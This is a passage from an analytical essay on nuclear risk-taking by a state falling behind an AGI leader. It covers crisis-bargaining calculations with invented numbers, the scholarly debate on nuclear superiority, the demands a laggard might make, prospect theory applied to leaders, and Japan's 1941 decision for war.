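Fearon's argument implies that however far the laggard falls behind, it can still create a danger that the leader has to take seriously. This makes escalation a usable threat, but it also gives the laggard less to fear from decline, and so less reason to gamble. In most of his examples of successful nuclear risk-taking, a state refuses a demand over something vital and the stronger state decides not to press it. An AGI leader that simply grows richer every year makes no demand for the laggard to refuse.

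### How much risk would a laggard accept?

A simple calculation gives the highest risk of catastrophe that a laggard would run to stop its decline. The numbers are invented, and the scale differs from the one used earlier for preventive war. Let D be the value of the laggard's future if it accepts decline, S the value if the leader agrees to a settlement, and −N the value after a nuclear catastrophe. The laggard's gain from a settlement is G = S − D.

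If the laggard starts a crisis, there is a probability r that it ends in catastrophe. If it does not, the leader yields with probability q and the laggard gets S. Otherwise the laggard is left with D. The crisis is therefore worth

−rN + (1 − r)(D + qG).

The laggard gambles if this is more than D, which is the case whenever

r < qG / (D + qG + N).

Suppose a settlement is worth 100 and catastrophe −1,000. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for a mild decline (D = 60), a decline that leaves the laggard with none of the settlement's value (D = 0), and a decline that its leaders consider half as bad as nuclear catastrophe (D = −500).

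| What decline is worth | Leader yields 1 time in 10 | Leader yields 5 times in 10 | Leader yields 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| −500 | 10.7% | 37.5% | 51.9% |

With an even chance of success, a lagging state facing mild decline would accept a risk of nuclear war of about one in fifty-four, while one that dreaded domination would accept more than one in three. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. A crisis that dangerous would make sense only for a government close to the bottom row.

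The result depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If N is 10,000, the limit in the middle column drops from 4.8 to 0.5 percent for D = 0, and from 37.5 to 3.1 percent for D = −500. Someone who thinks a full nuclear exchange would end the nation will find almost no decline worth a serious gamble. Leaders who expect to survive in bunkers, or who care more about their own power than about their cities, may use a much smaller N than their citizens would.

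The calculation simplifies in three ways. It treats r as something the laggard can choose, but a government that puts its missiles on alert doesn't know whether it has created a risk of 1 percent or 10. It also treats r and q as independent. A crisis frightens the leader into yielding only if it is dangerous, so a laggard can't expect a 90 percent chance of success from a crisis with a 1 percent risk. Finally, it assumes that a failed gamble leaves the laggard no worse off, but a leader that had just faced nuclear threats would probably tighten its export controls and speed up its own programme. If failure left the first laggard with 40 instead of 60, its limit would fall from 1.9 to 0.9 percent.

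Accepting decline may carry its own nuclear risk, for example if the weaker state responds by automating its launch orders. This risk would make gambling on escalation look better by comparison. The calculation also assumes that leaders weigh the odds calmly, which people facing a loss often don't do.

### Do bigger arsenals win crises?

N can differ between the two sides. A state with many more warheads could destroy more of its opponent's weapons before they were launched and would suffer less in return, so it should be willing to run more risk. Halving N from 1,000 to 500 raises the limit for D = 0 from 4.8 to 9.1 percent. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) builds a theory on this mechanism and tests it on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. By Kroenig's count, the states with larger arsenals achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time and those with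 smaller ones 15 percent, though often neither side did. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, puts the superior side's chances at more than ten times the inferior side's.

In the same year, Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compelling other states. It used a data set of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if it did not get one. Nuclear-armed states made 50 of these threats, counting each target separately, and ten succeeded, according to the Arms Control Association's review *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. States without nuclear weapons succeeded at a higher rate, and having a larger arsenal than the target made no difference.

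Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the limits of nuclear coercion partly by what the weapons can do. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, they argue that a state cannot seize a city by destroying it, and that destroying it as punishment would provoke sanctions, isolation and hostile alliances. China's nuclear weapons did not make Vietnam leave Cambodia in 1979, for instance. Leaders could in principle get around these limits as Schelling proposed, by raising the risk of nuclear war step by step. But Sechser and Fuhrmann find that leaders prefer to keep control and often choose not to use their arsenals as leverage, even when that may mean political defeat. This finding counts against any strategy that relies on raising that risk.

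The two sides disagree mainly about which cases to count. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that most crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 Congo hostage crisis as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington did not threaten Moscow and the Soviet Union only denounced the rescue. Kroenig replied on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, that nobody can cleanly separate compellence from deterrence even in the Cuban case, because the distinction depends on whether the status quo was Cuba before or after the missiles arrived. He therefore prefers to study every serious confrontation between nuclear states. He also thought it absurd that in his critics' data, weaker states made more successful threats than stronger ones.

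That result is less absurd than Kroenig suggests, because governments choose their crises. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that a target that foresees the danger and does not want to risk it will concede early. The states that stay in are therefore well matched in power and commitment, so neither predicts the winner. Arsenals should matter only when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan in 1945. Downes and Glaser think both camps have neglected this selection effect, and they repeat the argument in the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026).

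Downes and Glaser find only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened nuclear use, explicitly or tacitly. They judge about 30 percent successful: the American threat against Japan, one of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, and the Cuban crisis, in which both superpowers got something. With so few cases, changing one verdict moves the success rate by ten percentage points. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that nuclear crises work differently depending on whether anyone has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation, and that a study's results therefore depend on which crises it includes.

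A nuclear-armed state falling behind an AGI leader would find no encouraging precedent. Japan in 1945 and China in 1969 are poor comparisons because Japan had no nuclear weapons and China had very few. The closest match is the Soviet Union in 1962, which had far fewer long-range nuclear weapons than the United States. It still obtained concessions, but only by withdrawing its missiles from Cuba.

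In theory, selection also works against the laggard. An AGI leader would know about the laggard's arsenal and would take the risk of a crisis into account before deciding to press ahead. A leader that goes ahead anyway probably will not yield easily, and q is then below one half. The laggard could surprise the leader only by showing more resolve than expected or by revealing weapons the leader did not know about.

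If nuclear superiority matters, as Kroenig believes, China's position is poor for now, while Russia's is as good as that of the United States. Downes and Glaser argue that extra warheads don't matter once both sides have large forces that would survive an attack. China may reach that point in the 2030s, and it would then have lost little by waiting. Conventional superiority helps a state in crises generally, but Kroenig found that it has no clear effect when both sides have nuclear weapons. This is one of the few pieces of evidence on whether an AGI leader's stronger conventional forces would win it a nuclear crisis. It supports Fearon, but it rests on the same 20 crises.

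### Who would care more?

If the side that cares more wins a nuclear crisis, the laggard has its best chance when it cares more about avoiding decline than the leader cares about avoiding a slowdown. There is some support for the idea that weaker states may care more. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin, as summarised by Downes and Glaser, argue that states with small arsenals are likely to be highly resolved when they enter a nuclear crisis, because otherwise they would have conceded earlier, whereas strong states seldom have much at stake. Fearon similarly guesses that Kim Jong Un cares more about keeping power than his opponents care about ending his family's rule.

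The laggard would also differ from most coercers because it would believe its survival was at stake if it expected an AGI leader to dominate it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's case against nuclear threats depends on the observation that coercers rarely face such stakes. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* that a state in such a crisis might care little about international backlash or the precedent it set. He also notes that the record contains only 19 overt nuclear threats, which is a weak basis for ruling out success in the most important cases. Downes and Glaser expect nuclear demands from states that have large interests at stake, greater than the target's, and lack the conventional means to secure them. A laggard could meet both conditions, but it would probably lack the nuclear advantage that Downes and Glaser also list.

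But the leader has a great deal to lose too. Many of its officials believe that losing the race would put them at their rival's mercy. The leader may see no difference between slowing down and letting its rival win. It would also worry that giving in to one nuclear threat would invite others.

Suppose that, on the same scale, the leader's future is worth 100 if it keeps its full lead and 40 if it agrees to slow down, and that each side thinks the other will give way if the crisis ends without catastrophe. The leader would then hold out up to a risk of 60/1,100, or about 5.5 percent. The laggard would hold out up to 3.6 percent if decline is worth 60 to it, 9.1 percent if it is worth 0, and 54.5 percent if it is worth −500. So a laggard that faces only a loss of influence is less resolute than the leader and should lose the auction, while a laggard that would lose more than the leader gives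 up is more resolute.

Leaders cannot know these numbers for their rivals, and a laggard facing mild decline could make the same speeches about national survival as one that feared domination. A resolute laggard might therefore act recklessly early in a crisis to distinguish itself from a less resolute one. It might also misjudge the leading state, whose public often thinks the race is closer than it is.

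### What could the laggard ask for?

In a nuclear crisis, the lagging state might demand a slowdown in AI development, access to the leader's models and chips, or limits on how the leader uses AI.

The weaker state could see by satellite whether the leader had stopped building large data centres, but not whether the work had moved to smaller sites. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same computers, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. In another chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, discusses controls built into the chips, including ways to switch the chips off remotely, but he thinks these controls need careful design before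 they are acceptable for privacy and security. The weaker state would also have reason to distrust them if the leader had designed the chips.

Access is much easier to check, since the laggard either has the model or doesn't, but the leader would have to keep handing over new models. Brundage suggests offering countries early access to the benefits of AI as a reward for following agreed safety standards.

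Limits on how the leader uses AI would address the weaker state's worst fear most directly. For example, a promise not to use AI to hunt submarines would protect the weaker state's deterrent. But the weaker state could hardly verify that promise, because the same software might be used to track fishing boats. Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable through watermarks or separate hardware, with a group of leading states and companies enforcing the rules. Building such an arrangement would take patient cooperation, which nuclear threats tend to destroy.

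The time it takes to check a concession adds to the danger. A laggard that lowers its alert level as soon as the leader agrees gives up its leverage before it knows whether the leader has complied, but if it keeps its forces on alert until inspectors have checked the data centres, the risk of nuclear war accumulates. A risk of 1 percent a week comes to about 12 percent over three months, far more than a laggard facing mild or moderate decline would accept in the first table.

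A weaker state might have more success with a more modest demand, such as asking the leader to obey a safety rule both had already accepted. The leader could then comply without appearing to surrender. Brundage allows that, in extreme cases, a coalition of states might threaten force against a country whose AI programme posed a clear and imminent danger. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the country would have broken a defined standard. But a safety rule might do nothing to narrow the gap between the two states.

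A concession that only delays the gap is usually worth little. Suppose again that each year counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, and that the leader agrees to pause for two years, then pulls ahead as it would have done anyway. The laggard avoids only the first two years of an endless series of losses, which is worth 19 percent as much as a permanent settlement. With an even chance of success, the highest risk it would accept falls from 4.8 to 0.9 percent when D is 0, and from 37.5 to about 10 percent when D is −500. It would also have to start another crisis when the pause ran out. Five crises at 2 percent each carry a combined risk of nearly 10 percent.

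A state that is behind gains more from a delay if it can use the time. A seven-month pause, equal to China's average lag, would bring it roughly level with the United States if China kept working and the Americans stopped all work, including on models they haven't released. The United States would surely insist that both sides pause, which would leave the gap unchanged. Even then, China would gain time to build warheads and submarines, which would make its territory safer whatever happened in the AGI race.

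## How leaders weigh a sure loss against a gamble

The formula for how much nuclear risk a laggard would run assumed that leaders multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In experiments, most people don't do this when every option involves a loss.

Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people weigh a sure loss against a gamble. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's expected loss is larger, at 3,200, but 92 percent took it. When the same amounts were offered as gains, 80 percent preferred the sure 3,000.

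According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it is above or below a reference point, usually what they have now. Losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. Each further step away from the reference point matters less, so losing 4,000 feels less than a third worse than losing 3,000. People also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little, so an 80 percent chance of a loss feels a good deal better than a certain loss.

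Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these tendencies in 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts. The typical student thought a 95 percent chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $84, and so would gamble to avoid a sure loss of $90. The typical student also thought a 5 percent chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and so would pay more than the average loss of $5 to avoid the risk. All 25 students usually sought risk when a loss was likely, and most avoided it when a loss was unlikely.

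### A 2 percent chance of catastrophe

Tversky and Kahneman summed up the typical student in two formulas. A loss of x feels as bad as 2.25 × x^0.88, and a probability p of losing gets the weight

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

Suppose a laggard can accept a decline that brings a certain loss of 40, or start a crisis that would stop the decline but has a 2 percent chance of ending in a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000. The crisis has an average loss of only 20, so a government that compared average losses would start it. But the formula gives the 2 percent chance a weight of about 6 percent. Leaving out the 2.25, which multiplies both sides equally, the perceived loss is 40^0.88 = 25.7 for the decline and 0.0624 × 1,000^0.88 = 27.2 for the crisis. The crisis feels worse, so leaders who chose as the students did would accept the decline.

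The table shows how large a sure loss would feel as bad as various chances of losing 1,000.

| Chance of losing 1,000 | Weight it gets | Average loss | Sure loss that feels equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 20 | 43 |
| 10% | 17% | 100 | 134 |
| 25% | 29% | 250 | 248 |
| 50% | 45% | 500 | 408 |
| 90% | 77% | 900 | 748 |

If a laggard weighed risks as the students did, it would be more cautious than average losses alone would justify when the chance of catastrophe was below about 25 percent, and bolder when the chance was higher. A government that expected to lose 800 under domination would choose a war with a 90 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the war is worse on average. Prospect theory therefore suggests that leaders will gamble when they think catastrophe is likely whatever they do, and accept falling behind when gambling would add a small risk of catastrophe to an otherwise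 bearable future. Falling behind in AGI with a working nuclear deterrent usually looks like the second case, but a laggard that expected to lose its deterrent could easily see itself in the first.

The formula also suggests that leaders who would never have started a crisis might escalate quite freely once they were in a dangerous one. Raising the risk from zero to 2 percent adds 6 points of weight, but raising it from 40 to 42 percent adds little more than 1.

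How far this applies to nuclear war is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and they warn that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them altogether. Their own data show some of this unevenness. The students rated a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14, more than three times the gamble's average loss, but a 1 percent chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of only $3. A government that treated a 2 percent risk as zero would start the crisis without hesitation.

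### Which losses leaders count

Loss aversion had no effect in the example because both options were losses. It matters when a gamble could leave a state either better or worse off than its reference point. In that case, the choice of reference point can reverse the decision.

Suppose a laggard's position was worth 100 before the leader pulled ahead and will now settle at 60. It could try to sabotage the leader's data centres, with an even chance of getting back to 100 or ending up at 15 after the leader retaliates. If the laggard's leaders still measure from 100, they see a choice between a sure loss of 40 and an even chance of losing 85 or nothing, and the 1992 formulas predict that they choose sabotage. If they have got used to 60, they see the same gamble as an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 45, and the formulas predict that they reject it by a wide margin.

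Much therefore depends on how fast a government gets used to a smaller role. Levy, in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), reports evidence that people adjust to gains almost at once and to losses slowly. He suggests that political leaders will therefore tend to take excessive risks both to recover lost territory, reputation or domestic support and to hold on to recent gains. In an AGI race, the leading state could soon get used to its lead and see a slowdown as a loss, while the laggard still judged its position by the old balance of power, so both could feel they were only defending what they had.

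Expectations and ambitions can also set the reference point. China's government has promised "national rejuvenation" by the middle of the century, so its leaders might feel they were losing if the gap with the United States merely stopped closing. Russian leaders may still measure their country against the Soviet Union, which would mean they have not adjusted to its collapse in more than thirty years.

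Rose McDermott applied prospect theory to American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). Her best-known case is Jimmy Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Tehran. They had been captive for five months, negotiations had failed, and Carter faced an election. McDermott argued that he was still comparing his options with the situation before Iranians seized the embassy, so he chose the one that might recover all his losses at once, although it was among the most dangerous. The mission failed in the Iranian desert, and eight servicemen died.

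Jeffrey Taliaferro argues in *Balancing Risks* (2004) that great powers intervene in distant regions of little direct importance to their security, and persist when things go badly, because their leaders want to avoid losing relative power and prestige. These leaders would take smaller risks for equal gains. One of his cases is the American war in Korea in 1950–51. An AGI leader whose advantage did not extend to nuclear weapons would mostly take influence and allies abroad from the laggard. The laggard might therefore fight hard over a distant client state even if it didn't think its own survival was in danger.

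### What defeat does to the leader

Levy points out that voters may punish failures more than they reward successes. If they do, even a president who is not loss-averse would have to act as if he were. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke had already shown in 1994 how punishment at home can make a leader reckless. They called this gambling for resurrection, a phrase economists use for failing banks. The owners of an insolvent bank have a reason to make wild bets, because they keep any winnings while creditors or the state bear further losses. A president who is losing a war can be in the same position. If voters will remove him for a defeat and can do nothing worse to him for a bigger one, he may fight on long after the war has stopped serving the country.

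Hein Goemans tested a related idea on wars since the early nineteenth century in *War and Punishment* (2000). He found that leaders' fates depend on the kind of regime as well as on how badly they lose. Dictators who repress all opposition can usually survive a moderate defeat, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991, and fall only after a disastrous one. Democratic leaders tend to lose office after either kind of defeat, but after a moderate one they can return to private life. Leaders of mixed regimes, which exclude part of the population from power but cannot fully repress it, risk exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat, so a disastrous one can hardly make things worse for them.

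Invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100, leaving it peacefully at 0, and exile, prison or execution at −200. In a war that is going badly, settling now means a moderate defeat, while fighting on gives a 20 percent chance of victory and an 80 percent chance of a disaster that ends in punishment for any leader. Fighting on is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 200 = −140. A dictator who settles stays in office (100) and a democratic leader who settles leaves it peacefully (0), so both settle. The leader of a mixed regime is punished if he settles (−200), so he would fight on however small the chance of victory. If the democratic leader would only lose office after a disaster, fighting on is worth 20 to him and he gambles too, as Downs and Rocke feared.

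Goemans used this to explain why Germany, which he counts as a mixed regime, raised its war aims during the First World War as its prospects got worse. Its rulers feared that a modest peace would lead to revolution, so they needed gains large enough to compensate their population.

Later studies distinguish between regimes a little differently. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), found that how a war ends has relatively little effect on whether democratic leaders stay in office, and that these leaders fare relatively well after losing office, so concessions are less risky for them. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans argued in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that leaders who expect to leave through an election have little to gain from a conflict, while those who fear a coup or revolution have much less to lose.

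China and Russia are closer to Goemans's dictatorships than to his mixed regimes. If his categories hold, their rulers could survive considerable decline as long as their security services stayed loyal. Decline in an AGI race would also be slow and hard to blame on one person. Unlike a lost war, it would have no clear end point at which a ruler had to answer for it, and he could leave much of it to his successor. Technological decline by itself is therefore a weak reason to gamble for resurrection.

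A crisis could change this, because a ruler who publicly demanded that the leading state stop training new models and then backed down would suffer a visible defeat. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev two years after he withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and the humiliation was among their complaints, although they let him retire on a pension. A ruler who expected prison or death after backing down would have much less reason to fear a nuclear war, because it could not make his own fate much worse, even though it could be much worse for his country. In the formula for acceptable risk, his N would be close to what he loses by retreating. But he would need officers to carry out his orders, and they have families, and most of them would not share his fate if he fell.

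### Do these findings apply to governments?

Levy thinks the laboratory results are sound but that applying them to states is harder. Prospect theory describes individual choices, whereas groups usually make foreign policy. Experiments find that group discussion tends to push people towards a more extreme position instead of averaging their attitudes. That position may be riskier or more cautious, depending on the circumstances. Levy accepts that the theory fits better where one person dominates decisions, citing Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. Xi's China may be close enough to qualify.

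Laboratory stakes are also tiny. In response, Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, who let students in Beijing win about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still overvalued small chances, pricing a 5 percent chance of winning at about three times its average value even at the highest payoffs. But they could only win money. Researchers can hardly take three months' income from their subjects, let alone threaten them with anything like a war, so the evidence is thinnest for large losses. Levy notes that the usual taste for risk may not hold when the possible loss is catastrophic. Even experiments designed with foreign policy in mind often rely on students, as did the three in Boettcher's *The Prospects for Prospect Theory* (2004).

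Reference points are a bigger problem, because the theory does not predict them. Levy's example is Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait after he invaded it in 1990. Saddam may already have come to see Kuwait as his, so that withdrawal felt like a loss. Or he may have thought the situation before the invasion was so bad that war with the United States was worth risking, which would be an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without separate evidence of what he was thinking. *Prospect Theory in Political Science* (2004), a review of the field's first decade, still listed group decisions and reference points among the subjects that needed more work.

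Historians who know that a state gambled can nearly always find a reference point that makes its alternatives look like losses, and they can find a different one if the state backed down. Davis (2022), in *Better than a bet*, complains that many scholars treat behavioural findings as a source of plausible adjustments to rational models, which encourages critics to see the findings as leftovers without a theory. Statements made at the time don't settle which reference point leaders used, either. Mintz and Redd (2003) describe how leaders use framing to steer debates on national security, so an official who already wants a confrontation has a strong reason to describe the alternative as a loss.

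Levy therefore argues that anyone who uses prospect theory to explain a particular decision must show that it explains the choice better than a comparison of expected costs and benefits does. That requires records, made before the outcome was known, of what leaders thought they were losing and how likely they thought the gamble was to succeed. Japan's leaders left unusually full records of this kind in 1941.

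## Japan's decision for war in 1941

Between April and December 1941, Japan's prime minister, its foreign, war and navy ministers, and the heads of its army and navy staffs met 56 times to debate and decide policy toward China, the Soviet Union and the United States. They took the most important decisions from these Liaison Conferences to Imperial Conferences, where they explained them to the Emperor, who almost always listened in silence. *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), Nobutake Ike's translation of the records of both, shows what the leaders thought they would lose by staying at peace.

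Japan's leaders knew that the United States was much stronger. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and Japan could not threaten the American mainland. Jeffrey Record (2009) concludes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that they attacked out of pride and because the United States threatened to ruin Japan's economy.

### From China to the oil embargo

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. Its generals had not expected a long war, but by late 1941, 180,000 of their soldiers had died and Chiang Kai-shek's government was still fighting. The United States wanted Japan out of all of China but was not prepared to fight for that. However, Japan bought much of its war material from American companies, and from 1940 Washington cut off these supplies one after another, including aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper.

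Japan's leaders looked south for replacements. Malaya had rubber and tin, and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) had oil. The European countries that ruled these colonies either had fallen to Germany or were fighting for survival. In September 1940 Japan signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy, hoping to keep the United States out of the war. The US Army historian Louis Morton points out in *Japan's Decision for War* that the pact had the opposite effect, becoming one more obstacle to an agreement with Washington.

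Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 forced Japan to choose between joining the attack, as Foreign Minister Yosuke Matsuoka wanted, and moving south first, as the army wanted. On 2 July an Imperial Conference chose to move south. Japan would occupy southern Indochina, a French colony from which its aircraft could reach Singapore and the Philippines, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

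According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history that former Japanese officers wrote for the American occupation authorities, Japan's leaders thought the chance that Washington would respond by breaking off economic relations was fifty-fifty at most. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He meant to go on selling Japan some oil, because he thought a complete cut-off would drive it to attack the Dutch East Indies. But Japanese buyers now needed licences, and officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused every request. When Roosevelt returned from meeting Churchill in August and found that the oil had stopped, he let the ban stand. Britain and the Dutch joined the embargo. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States.

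Japan's leaders had not foreseen a complete embargo, and the American president had not intended one. Acheson thought an embargo was safe because "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster.

### The figures in front of them

At the end of July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil to fight for a year and a half. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the government's Planning Board, forecast that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In October Nagano told his colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour, or nearly 300,000 tons a month.

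By 5 November, the planners had a full oil budget for a war. They expected to have 8.4 million kilolitres in store at the start of December and wanted to keep 1.5 million of that in reserve. They expected Japan to use about 430,000 kilolitres a month in the first year.

| Year of war | New oil (million kilolitres) | Oil used | Left above the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 5.2 | 2.55 |
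| Second | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.3 | 4.75 | 0.7 |

Under Japan's plan, its oil stock at the end of the second year of war would exceed the reserve by only about 11 days' use. Most of the new oil had to come from captured Dutch fields. Home wells and synthetic fuel plants would yield only about 0.6 million kilolitres a year, so without the Dutch fields the stock above the reserve would run out after about 18 months. The captured fields delivered more than planned in the first year, but by 1944 the Americans had sunk so many tankers that little of the oil reached Japan.

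Japanese admirals had long held that their navy needed at least 70 percent of American tonnage for a fair chance in a defensive war. It had that in 1941, and it had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific while the United States had three. But the US Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the American navy by 70 percent, and the Japanese navy forecast that its ratio would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

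Nobody put a percentage on Japan's chance of winning a long war. On 5 September the Emperor asked General Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, whether victory was certain. Sugiyama said he couldn't promise it absolutely but thought Japan could probably win. According to Prince Fumimaro Konoe, the prime minister, the Emperor reminded Sugiyama that he had once expected to finish the war in China in about a month. Sugiyama replied that China was very large, and the Emperor asked whether the Pacific was not larger. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, would give assurances only about the first two years of a war. In August a mock cabinet of young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute had simulated such a war and concluded that Japan would lose.

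A briefing paper for the conference of 6 September considered how the war might end and called an American surrender "well-nigh" impossible. It expressed the hope that Japan's conquests, or Britain's defeat by Germany, would change American public opinion, and that the Americans would then accept a settlement rather than fight their way through a ring of fortified islands. Many officers also believed that Americans were too soft and divided for a long war. Admiral Nagano, in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, admitted that Japan could neither invade its enemy nor break the enemy's will to fight. After the first operations, he said, the outcome would depend mostly on the nation's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

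### From September to December

The conference of 6 September decided to complete preparations for war while diplomats kept negotiating with Washington. The Emperor broke his usual silence to read a poem by his grandfather about peace among nations. In the version of the decision among the papers of the Tokyo war crimes trial, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. Konoe apparently did not think this committed him to war, but General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, did.

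In October Konoe asked the army to offer to withdraw from China. The navy minister would not take a side. Tojo refused, and reportedly told Konoe that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes closed from the terrace of the Kiyomizu temple in Kyoto. Konoe resigned, and on 18 October Tojo became prime minister, with instructions from the Emperor to reconsider everything without regard to the September decision.

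The new cabinet's review ended on 1 November with a conference that lasted more than 16 hours. Finance Minister Okinori Kaya and Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo doubted that the American fleet would ever attack Japan, so they saw no need to fight at once. When Kaya asked when Japan could go to war and win, Nagano answered, "Now! The time for war will not come later!" The army's vice-chief of staff, Osamu Tsukada, conceded that the prospects were not bright and that nobody was willing to take responsibility for a long war. But he thought Japan could not go on as it was and had to fight. Kaya and Togo gave way the next day.

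On 5 November an Imperial Conference agreed to make the United States two last offers and to attack in early December if both failed. Tojo said he feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it "just sat tight". The first offer would have let Japanese troops stay in parts of China for about 25 years, and Washington rejected it. Under the second, Japan would leave southern Indochina at once, and the United States would sell Japan oil and stay out of its dealings with China.

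The American army and navy wanted more time to prepare, so Secretary of State Cordell Hull considered offering a three-month truce with some oil for civilian use. Chiang protested bitterly and Churchill supported him. Hull doubted that Japan would accept and feared that the offer would damage Chinese morale. On 26 November he instead handed over the Hull note, in which he asked Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. Many Japanese leaders took it as an ultimatum and feared that "China" included Manchuria. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor had sailed about a day earlier, although it had orders to turn back if the diplomats reached an agreement.

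At the end of November Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on without war, even with economic relations broken. Tojo answered that this would end in "gradual impoverishment". Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, another former prime minister, warned Tojo against risking sudden ruin to escape gradual ruin. On 1 December the Imperial Conference voted unanimously for war. Yoshimichi Hara, who usually spoke for the Emperor, said that giving in would throw away everything Japan had won since its war with China in the 1890s and that "the existence of our country is being threatened".

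Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, two days after the Soviet army began a counter-attack outside Moscow that ended Germany's hope of a quick victory. Japan's leaders had counted on German success to wear the Americans down. If they had waited a few more weeks, they might have seen that German success was in doubt.

### Why they chose war

Scott Sagan argues in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that the decision was not irrational, because the leaders had consistent aims and, after a long and painful debate, chose between two options they hated. Nagano's reasoning in September fits this view. He said that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, so it should fight. A government that expects certain ruin in peace and only probable ruin in war can logically choose war. Loss aversion would also have pushed Japan's leaders toward war, since they already counted their conquests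 in China as their own.

But the leaders left out options that might have been better than either. Morton and Record both think Japan might have kept the United States out, at least for a time, by attacking only British and Dutch colonies. In a Gallup poll of February 1941, only 39 percent of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan from taking Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Japan's navy insisted that Britain and the United States were inseparable. This view had some basis, because Roosevelt privately promised the British in early December that he would fight, but it is unclear whether Congress would have agreed. Japan could also have waited, as Kaya suggested.

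Dale Copeland treats Japan's decision as a choice for preventive war. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) he argues that states which depend on trade become dangerous when their leaders expect to lose it. The fleet forecasts and Nagano's "Now!" are strong evidence for his view. So is the prediction in the 6 September briefing paper that if Japan made concessions, a stronger United States was "sure to demand more and more". That prediction is almost exactly the commitment problem Powell later described.

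Japan could have waited several more months to attack if the fleet ratio had been its sole concern, since the ratio would fall by only five points in 1942. Oil and the American build-up in the Philippines ruled out that delay. Washington had sent heavy bombers to the islands to deter Japan, and Japanese planners concluded that they had to attack before March 1942, when the islands might be too strong.

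The preventive motive explains less well how Japan came to be in this position. Washington imposed the embargo because Japan had moved into southern Indochina, and the talks failed mainly because Japan would not leave China. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains this through domestic politics. In his account, the army and navy each backed the other's expensive programme in return for support for its own, and together the programmes required more resources than Japan had. Both services justified the programmes with convenient beliefs, such as that one more conquest would make the empire secure or that a firm stand would make its enemies back down.

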